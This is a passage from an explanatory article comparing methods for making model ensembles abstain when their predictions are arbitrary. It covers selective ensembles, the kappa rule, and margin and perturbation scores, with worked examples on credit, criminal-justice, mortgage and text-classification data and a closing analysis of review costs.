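Cooper and colleagues adopt the same convention, arguing that because an ensemble abstains to avoid inconsistent predictions, abstaining should not add to the disagreement. This is reasonable if the aim is to prevent contradictions, and selective ensembles do prevent them. Even if the training process is equally likely to produce a model that predicts either outcome for a person, two ten-model ensembles have only about a 1 in 4,300 chance of both predicting and giving opposite answers, so zero contradictions is roughly what one would expect from the vote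 requirement alone.

But a person may get a prediction from one ensemble and none from another. Take an applicant whom 80% of all possible models would accept. A ten-model ensemble predicts for her if at least nine models agree, which happens with probability

0.8¹⁰ + 10 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2 = 0.107 + 0.268 ≈ 0.376

The chance of nine or more votes against her is negligible. If the bank trains two such ensembles with different seeds, the probability that exactly one makes a prediction for her is 2 × 0.376 × 0.624, or 0.47. The probability that two single models disagree about her is 0.32, and for two plain majority votes of ten models it is at most 0.06. If receiving no prediction counts as a different outcome, the selective ensemble is less consistent for this applicant than either method it is meant to improve on.

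How much this matters depends on what the bank does with undecided applicants. Black and colleagues acknowledge in an ethics statement that no outcome may be worse for someone than an inconsistent one, and they expect a person or another procedure to take over when the ensemble abstains. If one ensemble would accept the applicant immediately and the other would send her to a reviewer who might reject her, the random seeds can again determine whether she gets the loan.

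The published results do not show how often two ensembles abstain on different people. Ten-model ensembles on the German data had similar abstention rates, with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, but two ensembles can both abstain on 29% of people without abstaining on the same people. Comparing ensemble sizes gives a partial answer, because the number of models a developer trains affects who gets a prediction. The abstention rate fell from 29.1% with ten models to 16.5% with 20, so on average at least 12.6% of people would get an abstention from the smaller ensemble and a prediction from the larger one.

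Black and colleagues do give a bound that counts abstention as a different outcome. If β is at least the expected abstention rate, then for a randomly chosen person

Pr(two selective ensembles return different outputs) ≤ 2(alpha + β)

Two ensembles can return different outputs only if at least one of them abstains or contradicts the true majority. Each abstains with probability at most β and contradicts the true majority with probability at most α, so their outputs differ with probability at most 2(α + β). By the same reasoning, a single ensemble fails to return the true majority with probability at most α + β.

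The bound is too loose to be reassuring about the small pools in the experiments. For ten models it is 2 × (0.05 + 0.291) = 68% on the German data and 19% on the income data, where the single networks gave conflicting predictions for only 8.7% of people. The bound is high partly because it allows for the worst case, in which the two ensembles never abstain on the same person. At an alpha of 0.05 it also cannot fall below 10%, even if neither ensemble abstains.

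Larger pools abstain less often when there is a clear majority. The applicant with 80% support gets a prediction with probability 0.80 from a pool of 20 models and almost certainly from a pool of 100. With 1,000 models, the developer can lower alpha to 0.005 and still almost never abstain on anyone with at least 60% support. If everyone had that much support, the bound would be about 1%. Training 1,000 models is feasible for small networks on credit records but expensive for large image models.

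Even so, some people remain at the threshold. With 100 models, 61 must agree, so someone with 60% support has a 0.46 probability of getting a prediction, and the probability that two ensembles differ on whether to predict is 0.50. With 1,000 models, people with about 53% support are in the same position. As the pool grows, the range of support in which the chance of abstention is close to 50% narrows and moves towards an even split. In most datasets fewer people will fall inside this range, but no finite pool removes it.

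A developer might try to save computing by starting with ten models and adding more only for people who fail the test. The ordinary p-value is not valid for this procedure, because each repeated test is another chance to pass by luck. If the developer keeps adding models and testing at the same alpha, even a person on whom the process is exactly split will eventually pass. *CITE* (2026) presents a test designed for this kind of sampling, again for language models. It limits the probability of wrongly certifying a chosen answer as the most common one, no matter when the user stops.

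### Reliable but narrow majorities

Larger pools abstain less often because narrower majorities pass the test. With 1,000 models, a 532–468 vote passes, although its self-consistency is 0.50, practically the lowest possible. Even the 15–5 vote that passes with 20 models scores only 0.61. Cooper and colleagues argue that a majority can be reliable and still arbitrary. The test may show that most models the training process could produce would accept an applicant, even when almost half would reject her. At the illustrative kappa of 0.75, Cooper and colleagues' ensemble would abstain on both votes.

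A defender of the selective ensemble can reply that such a vote no longer depends on luck. One objection to a 51–50 vote was that two more models might reverse it. If 53% of all possible models favour acceptance and the pool is large enough, retraining the pool with new seeds will nearly always give the same answer. The applicant's outcome is then as reproducible as a unanimous one.

The disagreement is about what makes a prediction arbitrary. If it is arbitrary because another run might have produced a different answer, a large selective ensemble largely solves the problem. So does a large plain majority vote, except for people on whom the models are almost evenly split. But if a prediction is arbitrary because many equally accurate models disagree with it, adding models doesn't help, since 47% of them will still disagree in a pool of a million.

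Cooper and colleagues have the stronger case when the developer could reasonably have set up training differently, because the true majority depends on the training process. A slightly different process could easily turn 53% support into 47%, and a large pool would then return the opposite answer just as reliably. Such a change would be much less likely to reverse a 90% majority.

They also object to using the majority as the reference point when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. The selective ensemble's theory follows the computer scientist Pedro Domingos in defining the reference prediction as the one with the lowest average loss from disagreeing with the models. This is the majority vote when both kinds of mistake are equally bad, but it can be the minority's answer when they aren't. Suppose 15 models predict that a borrower will repay and 5 that she will default, and that going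 against a "default" prediction counts four times as much as going against a "repay" prediction. Choosing "repay" then gives a total loss of 5 × 4 = 20 and choosing "default" gives 15, so the reference prediction is "default". The binomial test ignores this difference in losses and returns "repay".

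## Requiring a minimum level of agreement

Cooper and colleagues drop both the reference prediction and the significance test. Their ensemble predicts a person's class only if self-consistency reaches kappa, a minimum that the user sets between 0.5 and 1. The ensemble abstains if the majority is too narrow, even when no amount of retraining would reverse it.

### The kappa rule

The algorithm is Breiman's bagging with one added condition. If the agreement between the models' votes on a person is below the minimum level, kappa, the ensemble abstains instead of returning the majority's class.

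Cooper and colleagues usually train 101 models and set kappa to 0.75, though they say the right value depends on the task. With 101 models, an 86–15 vote scores 0.745 and an 87–14 vote scores 0.759, so at least 87 models must agree. A kappa of 0.758 would give the same rule, because no vote scores between those two values. The lowest kappa allowed, 0.5, is slightly stricter than a plain majority vote. It requires at least 56 of the 101 votes, because narrower splits score just under 0.5.

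In a large pool where a share q of the models agree, self-consistency is close to 1 − 2q(1 − q). Solving for q gives the majority that a given kappa requires:

q = (1 + √(2·kappa − 1)) / 2

A kappa of 0.6 requires a majority of about 72%, 0.75 requires 85% and 0.9 requires 95%. A user could easily misread 0.75 as a three-quarters majority, but a 75% majority scores only about 0.63.

The scale comes from the statistical idea of variance, here the average loss from comparing the predictions of two models. If a false positive costs C₀₁, a false negative costs C₁₀, and B₀ and B₁ of the B models vote for each class, the variance for one person is

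(C₀₁ + C₁₀)·B₀·B₁ / (B·(B − 1))

Doubling both costs doubles the variance without changing any predictions. Cooper and colleagues wanted a measure of disagreement alone, so they left the costs out. When both costs are 1, the variance is 1 minus self-consistency. With two classes, self-consistency ranks people in the same order as the size of the majority, so counting pairs of models changes the scale but not who counts as more uncertain.

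The costs of mistakes still affect how the models vote. Most classifiers estimate a probability and predict "positive" when it reaches a cut-off, which in theory should be C₀₁ / (C₀₁ + C₁₀). The cut-off is one half if a false positive and a false negative are equally bad, and one quarter if the false negative is three times as bad. Suppose 101 models estimate a patient's probability of disease, and their estimates range from 0.2 to 0.4. At a cut-off of one half, they all vote "healthy" and self-consistency is 1. At one quarter, they split, and the ensemble may abstain. Cooper and colleagues used a cut-off of one half in all their experiments.

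### A known majority or a large one

For a given number of models, the kappa rule and the selective ensemble's test each amount to requiring a minimum number of votes. The table compares these minimums for two classes.

| Models | Votes needed at alpha 0.05 | Self-consistency of that vote | Votes needed at kappa 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | impossible | – | 5 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.80 | 9 |
| 15 | 12 | 0.66 | 13 |
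| 20 | 15 | 0.61 | 18 |
| 101 | 61 | 0.52 | 87 |
| 1,000 | 532 | 0.50 | 854 |

With ten models, the two rules are identical. As the pool grows, the test requires a smaller majority, approaching one half, while the kappa rule still requires about 85%. With 101 models, a developer would have to set alpha at about one in ten trillion to make the test as strict as a kappa of 0.75, and would need a different alpha for each pool size.

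Adding models therefore makes the test more likely, and the kappa rule less likely, to give a prediction to the applicant whom 80% of all possible models would accept. With ten models, she gets a prediction with probability 0.38 under either rule. With 20, the probability is 0.80 under the test and 0.21 under the kappa rule. With 101, it is almost 1 under the test and about 0.07 under the kappa rule. The test requires only good evidence of which answer most models would give, and a larger pool provides that evidence. Kappa sets how large the majority must be. As the pool grows, her self-consistency settles at 0.68, which makes it clearer that her majority is too small.

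Cooper and colleagues object that the selective ensemble only moves arbitrariness into the rule for combining votes, since a majority can be reliable and still narrow. The table shows that how narrow a passing majority can be depends on the size of the pool. Black and colleagues used at most 20 models in their experiments, and no vote narrower than 15–5 could pass. The objection is much stronger against pools of hundreds of models, which the selective ensemble needs to combine a low alpha with few abstentions.

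Their complaint about unequally serious errors is a weaker reason to prefer the kappa rule. A developer can set each model's cut-off according to how serious each kind of error is and then apply either rule to the votes. The kappa rule also requires the same level of agreement for both classes, so a hospital that wanted near-unanimity before sending a patient home, but not before ordering another scan, would need two values of kappa.

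The kappa rule also lacks the selective ensemble's guarantee. Self-consistency in a pool only estimates how often models from the training process would agree, and the algorithm doesn't account for error in that estimate. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, warn that measures of agreement can make inconsistent cases look consistent. For example, the applicant with 80% support has a true self-consistency of 0.68, which is too low for a kappa of 0.75, but a pool of ten models would pass her 38% of the time.

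Lockfisch and colleagues found that on medical data, abstaining ensembles of as few as five models substantially reduced conflicting predictions and improved accuracy. With five models, a kappa of 0.75 requires a unanimous vote.

Larger pools reduce the estimation error but still leave some people on the borderline. With 101 models and a kappa of 0.75, someone with 90% support gets a prediction about 92% of the time, and someone with 85% support gets one a little under half the time. Two ensembles trained on different resamples would disagree roughly half the time about whether to predict for the person with 85% support. As the pool grows, the borderline moves towards an even split under the test but stays near 85% support under the kappa rule. Which rule leaves more people on the borderline depends on how support is distributed in the data.

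Cooper and colleagues added another round of bootstrapping to check whether whole ensembles agree with one another, and found that nearly everyone scored 1. But they never count an abstention as a disagreement, so the check could not detect people who get a prediction from one ensemble and none from another.

A developer who wants a majority that is both large and well established can test whether true support exceeds 85% instead of 50%. With 101 models and a 5% risk of error, the ensemble would need about 93 matching votes rather than 87 to make a prediction about a person, so it would abstain more often.

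### Voting with single models or whole ensembles

When single models vary a lot, the kappa rule can leave most people without a prediction. Cooper and colleagues therefore tested two versions. In the *simple* version, each of the 101 votes comes from a single model. In the *super* version, each vote comes from a bagged ensemble, which takes a majority vote among its own models and never abstains. The kappa rule then applies to the votes of the 101 ensembles. For COMPAS and the income data, each inner ensemble had 51 models, so the super version used 5,151 models. For larger datasets, the inner ensembles had between 15 and 21 models.

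The super version abstains less because the inner votes turn narrow majorities into wide ones. Suppose 60% of the models that the training process could produce predict that a borrower will repay. In the simple version, the vote will be close to 60–40, self-consistency will be about 0.52, and the ensemble will abstain. But if 51 models from this process vote, "repay" wins about 93% of the time. A pool of these inner ensembles would have a self-consistency of about 0.86, easily meeting the minimum.

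This calculation overstates the effect because it treats all the models as independent. The 51 models in an inner ensemble train on resamples of a single resample, so they share its quirks, and the inner ensembles disagree more often than they would if all the models were independent. With independent models, about 57% support among single models would be enough for the super version to predict.

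The extra predictions add errors because they are for people on whom single models disagree. An inner vote of 26 to 25 counts the same as one of 51 to 0, so the super version can be highly consistent about someone even when the data barely favor one class. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the inner majorities may happen to pick the wrong class for such people.

The super version also weakens their case against the selective ensemble. They reject bagging on its own because a 51–50 vote is arbitrary, but then use bagging to produce each of the 101 votes. High agreement among the inner ensembles indicates that a majority vote would come out the same way on another resample, which is close to what the selective ensemble's test establishes, but not that single models largely agree. Anyone who accepts the argument against narrow majorities therefore has reason to use the simple version.

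The super version makes more sense for an institution that would use a bagged ensemble anyway. The relevant alternatives to its system are other bagged ensembles, not single models, so it is reasonable to measure how often those ensembles would disagree. Cooper and colleagues also tried averaging the models' probabilities instead of counting their votes, and found no major difference in the results.

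Both versions can be practical to run on ordinary tabular data. On the researchers' cluster, the random forest experiments took just under an hour for the income data and less than six hours for about 244,000 mortgage applications.

### Errors and abstentions

The table gives results for random forests at a kappa of 0.75 on three datasets. The income data (Old Adult) cover 30,162 people, and the task is to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000. The COMPAS data cover 6,167 defendants. The mortgage data are applications made in New York in 2017, which lenders reported under the US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). Single-forest errors are averages over everyone in the group, while the other errors cover only the decided group.

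| People | Error, single forest | Undecided, simple | Error, simple | Undecided, super | Error, super |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, women | 9.0% | 11.2% | 4.2% | 2.0% | 6.6% |
| Income, men | 21.2% | 28.4% | 10.7% | 5.4% | 17.3% |
| COMPAS, non-white | 36.9% | 53.9% | 23.3% | 10.6% | 32.3% |
| COMPAS, white | 35.9% | 53.6% | 23.9% | 10.8% | 30.2% |
| Mortgages, Hispanic or Latino | 19.1% | 33.9% | 5.8% | 9.5% | 13.7% |
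| Mortgages, other applicants | 18.0% | 30.3% | 6.3% | 8.1% | 12.7% |

For every group, the simple version made fewer errors than the super version among the people it decided, but left at least three times as many undecided. On the income data as a whole, single forests misclassified 17% of people. The error rate among decided people was 8% for the simple version and 14% for the super version. Among the people the simple version left undecided, the error rate was close to 40%.

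Cooper and colleagues report abstention rates only separately for men and women, but the overall rates can be estimated from the error rates. Single forests erred on 17% of everyone, which implies that about two-thirds of the people were men. The simple version therefore abstained on about 23% of people overall, and the super version on about 4%.

Most of the fall in the error rate from 17% to 8% came from leaving people out. Out of 1,000 people, a single forest misjudges about 170. The simple version decides about 773 and misjudges 62 of them. If a plain majority vote decided the remaining 227 and got 40% of them wrong, it would add 91 errors, for a total of 153. Voting would therefore prevent about 17 errors, while abstaining would withhold 91 wrong predictions and 136 right ones. The super version's results are consistent with the 40% figure, since it decides about 184 more people than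 the simple version and its higher error rate implies that it misjudges roughly 40% of them.

Forests were a poor starting point for COMPAS. A single logistic regression gave every defendant a prediction and misjudged 33% of them. The super version with forests abstained on 11% and still misjudged 30% to 32% of the rest, and it required training thousands of forests. The fairest comparison for an abstaining ensemble is with the best ordinary model available rather than the average member of its own pool.

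The type of model affects how often the ensemble abstains at least as much as the rule does. On COMPAS, the simple version abstained on 22% to 23% of people when it used logistic regression, 54% when it used random forests and 62% to 64% when it used single decision trees. Changing a few training records can alter the structure of a decision tree but usually shifts a logistic regression only slightly.

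These abstention rates are much higher than the selective ensemble's, probably because the pools of models differed. Black and colleagues' ten-model ensembles abstained on 1% to 5% of cases in most of their experiments, even though the test at that size requires a 90% majority, slightly more than kappa does here. Their neural networks differed only in their random seeds or in a single training record, whereas Cooper and colleagues trained every model on a different bootstrap resample. Cooper and colleagues did not apply the selective ensemble's test to their own pools, but with 101 models it abstains when self-consistency is below about 0.52, and nearly a quarter of the people in the COMPAS data scored about 0.5. The test would therefore have left very roughly a quarter undecided, compared with more than half under the kappa rule.

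### Agreement on wrong answers

Cooper and colleagues argue that errors must be more common in the undecided group, because disagreement between models is itself a source of error. Their argument assumes that errors from other sources, such as unreliable labels or an unsuitable type of model, are equally common in both groups. The income results fit this conclusion, but the error rate in the decided group can be lower than in the undecided group and still be high.

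Their results on predicting who had public health insurance in California, from 138,554 census records, are the clearest example. With logistic regression, the simple version abstained on only about 1.5% of people. Among the rest, it was wrong about 30% of white people and 33% of non-white people, and single models had done almost as well. With decision trees, it abstained on about 60% and was wrong about 18% and 21% of the rest. Logistic regression models trained on so many records barely differ from one another, so they mostly make the same mistakes, and requiring a kappa of 0.75 filters out almost nothing.

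The New York mortgage data show the same contrast with better models. Logistic regression made no prediction for about 2% of applicants and misjudged 16% to 19% of the rest. Decision trees made no prediction for 41% to 47% and misjudged only 3% to 4% of the rest. A regulator who required every lender to use a kappa of 0.75 would therefore set neither a standard of accuracy nor a limit on how many people go without a prediction.

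### Which predictions survive

A high kappa can also remove one kind of prediction almost entirely. On a version of the German credit data with 690 applicants, single decision trees predicted good credit for 71% of applicants on average. The simple version of the ensemble made predictions for only 35% of applicants, and of these it predicted good credit for 98% of the men and almost all the women. It would therefore reject fewer than one in 100 applicants, compared with 29 for an average tree.

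The same happened in two larger datasets. Single trees predicted that 23% to 25% of credit card customers in Taiwan would default, but the simple version predicted default for 3% to 4% of those it made a prediction for. For the New York mortgages, the share of predicted approvals rose from 73–77% to about 95%.

One likely reason is that most people in these datasets have the same outcome. If seven applicants in ten are good risks, a tree has many examples of good risks to learn from and few of bad ones, so the 87 votes needed for a rejection are much harder to reach than the 87 for an acceptance. The super version reduced the imbalance but did not remove it. It predicted good credit for 84% to 88% of the German applicants for whom it made a prediction.

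A low error rate in the decided group can therefore be misleading. The simple version misjudged about 10% of the German applicants it made decisions on, compared with 32% to 33% for single trees, but almost all of its decisions were approvals. A bank that used it would have automated its approvals and left nearly all its rejections to whatever procedure handles undecided cases.

The German figures are less certain than the others because the dataset has so few records. Cooper and colleagues trained just over a million random forests on it, 1,001 for each of 1,000 random divisions into training and test sets, before their estimates settled. Average self-consistency was 0.77, but the error rate for women still varied between divisions with a standard deviation of more than six percentage points. A bank with a few hundred past customers can't make up for scarce data by training more models,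 and it would have little basis for judging how well any particular kappa works.

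## Scoring disagreement from probabilities and nearby inputs

The selective ensemble and the kappa rule both turn each model's output into a yes or no before comparing the models. A model that puts an applicant's probability of repaying at 0.51 counts the same as one that puts it at 0.99. If ten models all estimate 0.51, the vote is 10–0 and self-consistency is 1, although a small change to any model could reverse its prediction. If five estimate 0.51 and five estimate 0.49, the vote is 5–5, although their estimates barely differ.

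Other researchers have measured disagreement from the models' probabilities. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, used information theory to measure how much the good models' probabilities for one person differ, with zero meaning they are identical. Hsu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation*, note that such measures avoid overstating disagreement in cases like the 5–5 vote. But probabilities can differ without changing any decision, since models that estimate 0.70 and 0.95 both predict repayment.

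### The margin and the perturbations

In September 2026, Banerjee and colleagues proposed a score that starts from the *margin*, the distance between the models' average probability and 0.5. They then make slightly altered copies of the person's input and subtract the average amount by which each model's probability changes. For M models and S altered copies, the score is

|f̄(x) − 0.5| − (1/(M·S)) · Σ |f(x) − f(v)|

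where x is the original input, f̄(x) is the models' average probability, and the sum covers every pairing of a model f with an altered copy v.

Suppose three models put an applicant's probability of repaying at 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70. The average is 0.80 and the margin is 0.30. If the alterations change the three probabilities by 0.06, 0.12 and 0.18 on average, the mean change is 0.12 and the score is 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18. For an applicant with an average of 0.55 and a mean change of 0.10, the score is 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05. The highest possible score is 0.5.

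The ensemble returns a prediction if the score reaches a threshold, and otherwise sends the case to an expert. (One definition in the paper has this inequality reversed, but the printed algorithm has it the right way round.)

Banerjee and colleagues tested the score on language models, which convert text into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers. Because words can't be changed by tiny amounts, the researchers varied the embedding instead, drawing random points at a fixed distance from the original. They set that distance to a small fraction of the typical gap between an example and its nearest neighbour in the training data.

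A wide margin does not guarantee broad agreement. If the average is 0.80, almost 40% of the models could still predict the opposite class, with each of them estimating just under 0.5 and the others estimating 1.0. The average must be at least 0.925 or at most 0.075 to guarantee the 85% majority that a kappa of 0.75 requires.

A narrow margin also does not imply disagreement. Ten models that all estimate 0.55 have a margin of 0.05, and so do ten that split evenly between 0.95 and 0.15, but the kappa rule would predict in the first case and abstain in the second. An ensemble that uses the margin as its score will therefore abstain on some people because their outcome is hard to predict, even if every model agrees about them. This helps avoid errors, but it goes beyond the original complaint about arbitrary choices between models.

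### An earlier score from a single model

In *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of checking nearby inputs to predict disagreement without training a whole pool of models. They used language models to classify rows of a table. A program rewrote each row as sentences such as "The age is 42", and they then *fine-tuned* the model, or trained it further, on between 64 and 512 labelled examples.

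In the first experiment, several models were fine-tuned on an artificial problem with two features, changing only the random seed. The models were similarly accurate, but each had scattered patches of odd predictions, even in regions where the answer should have been clear. The patches fell in different places with each seed, so a confident prediction could come from a patch that another seed would not have produced. Checking nearby points can expose such a patch, because the model's predicted probability changes abruptly at the patch's edge.

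Their score is the average probability of the predicted class at nearby points, minus the average absolute change from the original probability. Suppose a model gives an applicant a probability of 0.95, half the nearby points also get 0.95 and the other half get 0.55. The average probability is 0.75 and the average change is 0.20, so the score is 0.55. The formula simplifies to the original probability minus twice the average fall, counting any rise as zero.

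To test the score, Hamman and colleagues fine-tuned 40 models for each dataset, with a tolerance of two percentage points. Between 17% and 23% of people in the German credit data, and 10% to 11% in the income data, got conflicting predictions from at least two of the 40. They then used a *rank correlation*, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, to check whether the score from one model ranked people in the same order as the actual disagreement between models. With 128 training examples, the correlation on the income data was 0.96, compared with 0.62 for the model's own probability. On the German data, the score did slightly worse than the probability, at 0.54 against 0.57.

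The scores are appealing because they take less time to produce than an ensemble. Training 100 models and running them on the income data took about nine hours, while training one model and calculating its scores took about 24 minutes.

Hamman and colleagues also applied the score to about 100,000 hospital records and found that 20% of predictions were confident but unstable, with a probability of at least 0.75 and a score below 0.75. This figure may be unreliable, because the same breakdown gives another 22% of predictions a probability below 0.75 and a score above 0.75. That is impossible under their formula, since the score can never exceed the probability from which it starts.

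Their theorem gives little practical assurance either. It bounds the chance that the fine-tuned models' average probability is much lower than the score from one model. With the 30 nearby points they used, it guarantees only an 8% chance that the average is no more than 0.3 below the score. Raising that to 95% would take more than 1,000 points. The bound also holds only above a minimum error that, as they acknowledge, nobody can compute directly.

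### How close a small ensemble comes to the full set

Banerjee and colleagues prove a different result, about whether a small ensemble's score will be close to the whole Rashomon set's score. They assume that the ensemble's models are drawn independently at random from the set. They also assume stability, meaning that no model's probability for the person differs from the set's average by more than some amount a, and smoothness, meaning that no model's probability changes by more than b when the input shifts by the chosen distance.

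If the whole set gives the person a score at or above the threshold, the chance that a small ensemble's score falls more than t below the threshold is at most

2·exp(−M·t²/(8a²)) + 2·exp(−S·t²/(8b²)) + 2·exp(−M·t²/(8b²))

All three terms shrink exponentially as the ensemble uses more models and more altered copies. If a is 0.1, b is 0.05 and there are 100 altered copies, the bound for a shortfall t of 0.1 is about 5% with 30 models but 59% with ten. The researchers allowed a shortfall of only 0.01 in their experiments, where a 5% bound would take about 3,000 models and well over 1,000 copies. They acknowledge that the bound is conservative, and their small ensembles did much better than it guarantees.

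The stability assumption excludes many of the people for whom abstention matters most. If the average probability is 0.80 and no model is more than 0.1 away from it, all the models give at least 0.70 and predict the same class. For someone whose models range from 0.2 to 0.9, a is at least 0.35 and the bound is far weaker. The theorem also covers only people for whom the whole set of models would make a prediction, so it limits unnecessary abstentions but doesn't limit predictions that the ensemble should have withheld. Smoothness is a reasonable assumption for many neural networks, but a decision tree's output jumps at every split, so b can be large and the guarantee weak.

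### Errors that escape review

The experiments covered four yes-or-no tasks, two on text and two on tables. MRPC asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, and SST-2 asks whether a film review is positive or negative. One table task uses the income data, and the other uses a bank's records to predict which customers will open a term deposit. The researchers fine-tuned the language models BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019) on the text tasks, and T0 (2021) on the tables.

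For each combination of task and base model, they built a pool of 100 fine-tuned models that differed only in their random seeds and had error within 0.03 of the best model's. From the pool they drew 500 ensembles of each size, with up to 30 models for the text tasks and up to ten for the tabular tasks. They compared these ensembles with the whole pool, using a threshold that capped the share of cases sent to review.

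Changing only the random seed can substantially change a fine-tuned model's answers. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa with five seeds on a set of yes-or-no questions. The five models' accuracies typically differed by a fraction of a percentage point, but any two models disagreed on about 5% of the questions on average.

On MRPC with BERT, Banerjee and colleagues found that the share of errors escaping review fell from about 0.4 with one model to 0.25 with three and 0.15 with all 100. The table gives approximate figures for five of the six combinations. It omits RoBERTa on SST-2 because the paper doesn't break down the outcomes for that combination. The table's figures come from the average outcomes in the paper's appendix, so they differ slightly from the estimates above.

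| Task and base model | Undecided, 1 model | Undecided, 10 models | Undecided, all 100 | Errors that escape, 1 model | Errors that escape, 10 models | Errors that escape, all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC, BERT | 21% | 31% | 38% | 45% | 21% | 12% |
| MRPC, RoBERTa | 16% | 22% | 26% | 50% | 33% | 30% |
| SST-2, BERT | 15% | 19% | 24% | 39% | 29% | 19% |
| Bank customers, T0 | 24% | 26% | 36% | 51% | 44% | 29% |
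| Income, T0 | 25% | 28% | 35% | 47% | 39% | 29% |

MRPC with BERT, the main example in the paper, was the most favourable case. On the two tabular datasets, ten models still missed about 40% of errors. Even the whole pool missed 29% of them, because the models confidently agreed on wrong answers.

Larger ensembles caught more errors mainly by abstaining more often. Banerjee and colleagues write at one point that the share of MRPC cases sent to review fell as ensembles grew, but their outcome counts show that it rose. Out of 1,000 sentence pairs, a single BERT model returned 68 wrong predictions and withheld 124 right ones, while the whole pool returned 17 wrong predictions and withheld 253 right ones. Without abstaining, they would have had error rates of about 15% and 14%.

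A single model with a stricter threshold would also have sent more cases to review and let fewer errors through. The researchers used nearly the same threshold for every ensemble size, so their results do not show how much better an ensemble is than a single model at the same abstention rate. A larger single model is another possible alternative to an ensemble. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, found that one bigger network could match an ensemble's estimates of uncertainty, but such a network would still not show directly whether retraining would change a person's prediction.

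Small ensembles came close to the whole pool's decisions. On MRPC with BERT, a single model had the same outcome as the pool on 73% of cases, counting both whether the prediction was right and whether the case went to review. This rose to 83% for three models, 89% for ten and 91% for 30. Most of the remaining difference at 30 models came from the roughly 7% of all cases where the ensemble predicted and the pool abstained, while the reverse almost never happened. The small ensembles had a threshold 0.01 lower than the pool's, which explains at least part of this imbalance.

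The comparison favors the small ensembles because each was sampled from the pool it was compared with. The pool is also a narrow standard because its models differed only in their seeds. In the small pools that Frohnapfel and colleagues found adequate, the models also differed in training data and hyperparameters.

### What the perturbations add

Banerjee and colleagues also checked how well their score tracked the share of model pairs in the pool that disagreed about each case. On the income data, the rank correlation was 0.73 when the score was computed from one model and 0.87 when it was computed from ten. They report a correlation of 0.01 for Hamman and colleagues' earlier score.

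That comparison is unfair to the earlier score. Banerjee and colleagues calculated it for one fixed class, so a confident and stable "no" scored close to zero, whereas Hamman and colleagues had used the class the model predicted. Calculated that way, the earlier score minus 0.5 equals a variant that Banerjee and colleagues tested separately, unless the average over nearby points falls on the other side of 0.5 from the model's prediction. This variant reached 0.71 with one model, so most of the improvement came from adding models rather than from the new formula.

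The perturbations contributed little. With ten models, the margin alone had a correlation of 0.87 on the income data, the same as the full score. On MRPC with BERT, it had a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.89 for the full score. The gap was wider with five models, 0.85 compared with 0.89. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that combining the two parts works better, but the gain is small for the extra computation. With ten models and 100 altered copies, each case takes 1,010 model evaluations instead of ten. An institution would do well to try the average probability first and add perturbations only if they improve results on its own data.

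These results may not carry over to other systems. The base models are old and far smaller than the leading language models of 2026. Altering embeddings also requires access to them, which companies often do not give outside users. Finally, the tasks had only two classes. With three or more, the predicted class can have a probability of only 0.4, so the distance from 0.5 no longer shows how close a prediction is to changing.

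Banerjee and colleagues also assume that reviewers are always right, which may not hold for MRPC. In *Human vs. Muppet* (2019), BERT beat the majority vote of five crowd workers on this task, partly because the workers had imprecise guidelines while BERT had thousands of training examples. BERT did worse than the workers when it had 1,000 examples or fewer. Reviewers like these could turn some right predictions into wrong ones, and the whole pool sent 253 right predictions to review for every 1,000 sentence pairs.

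## Choosing the threshold: people left undecided against errors avoided

Someone has to choose the threshold, whatever score an ensemble uses. A stricter threshold prevents more wrong predictions but leaves more people without a decision. The right threshold depends on how much harm errors do, how many resources reviews take, and how often the reviewers are wrong.

### What an abstention costs

Let a be the abstention rate, and let e_U and e_D be the error rates of a plain majority vote in the undecided and decided groups. Everyone belongs to one group or the other, so the vote's error over all people is

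total error = a × e_U + (1 − a) × e_D

Moving the threshold shifts people between the decided and undecided groups but doesn't change the total number of errors the ensemble's vote would make across both. Suppose the vote would be wrong about 20% of all applicants. If the ensemble abstains on a quarter of them, and the vote would have been wrong about 44% of that quarter, the error rate in the decided group is 12%, because 0.25 × 0.44 + 0.75 × 0.12 = 0.20. The overall error rate falls only if the undecided quarter get better decisions than the vote would have given them.

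Assume that a human reviewer makes those decisions. Let E be the cost of a wrong decision, R the cost of a review and r the probability that the reviewer is wrong. If the ensemble's prediction for a person has a probability p of being wrong, using it costs p × E on average, while a review costs R + r × E. The review is cheaper when

p > r + R/E

With a review cost of 2, an error cost of 10 and a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time, the ensemble should abstain when p, the probability that its prediction is wrong, is above 0.1 + 2/10 = 30%. For an applicant with p at 25%, the expected cost is 2.5 for the prediction and 3 for the review. At 40%, the expected cost of the prediction rises to 4, while that of the review stays at 3.

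Expensive reviews can make abstaining pointless. If a review cost 5, the threshold would be 60%. With two classes, predicting the more likely one is wrong at most half the time, so the ensemble should predict for everyone. The reviewers' error rate also has to be their rate on the cases sent to them. Reviewers who misjudge 10% of all applicants might misjudge 25% of the difficult ones, which would raise the threshold from 30% to 45%.

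When one kind of mistake is worse than the other, each prediction needs its own threshold. Suppose that missing a disease carries a loss of 50, treating a healthy patient 10, and a review 2, and that reviewers misjudge 10% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. For a patient whose probability of disease is d, the expected loss is 50d for a "healthy" prediction, 10(1 − d) for a "sick" prediction, and 2 + 0.1 × [50d + 10(1 − d)], or 3 + 4d, for a review. A review has the lowest expected loss when d is between about 6.5% and 50%. The hospital should therefore be about 93.5% sure that a patient is healthy before sending them home without a review, but can start treatment without one once disease is more likely than not.

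The cost rule applies to each person separately, so the threshold can be wrong even when the average error in the undecided group is high. When Banerjee and colleagues combined 100 BERT models to compare sentence pairs, the ensemble abstained on 38% of the pairs and would have been wrong on about a third of those. At the costs above, reviewing the whole undecided group would save a little money. But the group presumably includes pairs on which the ensemble was barely better than chance, so its error on others must have been well below 30%, and reviewing those other pairs would cost more than it saved.

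### Matching votes to error rates

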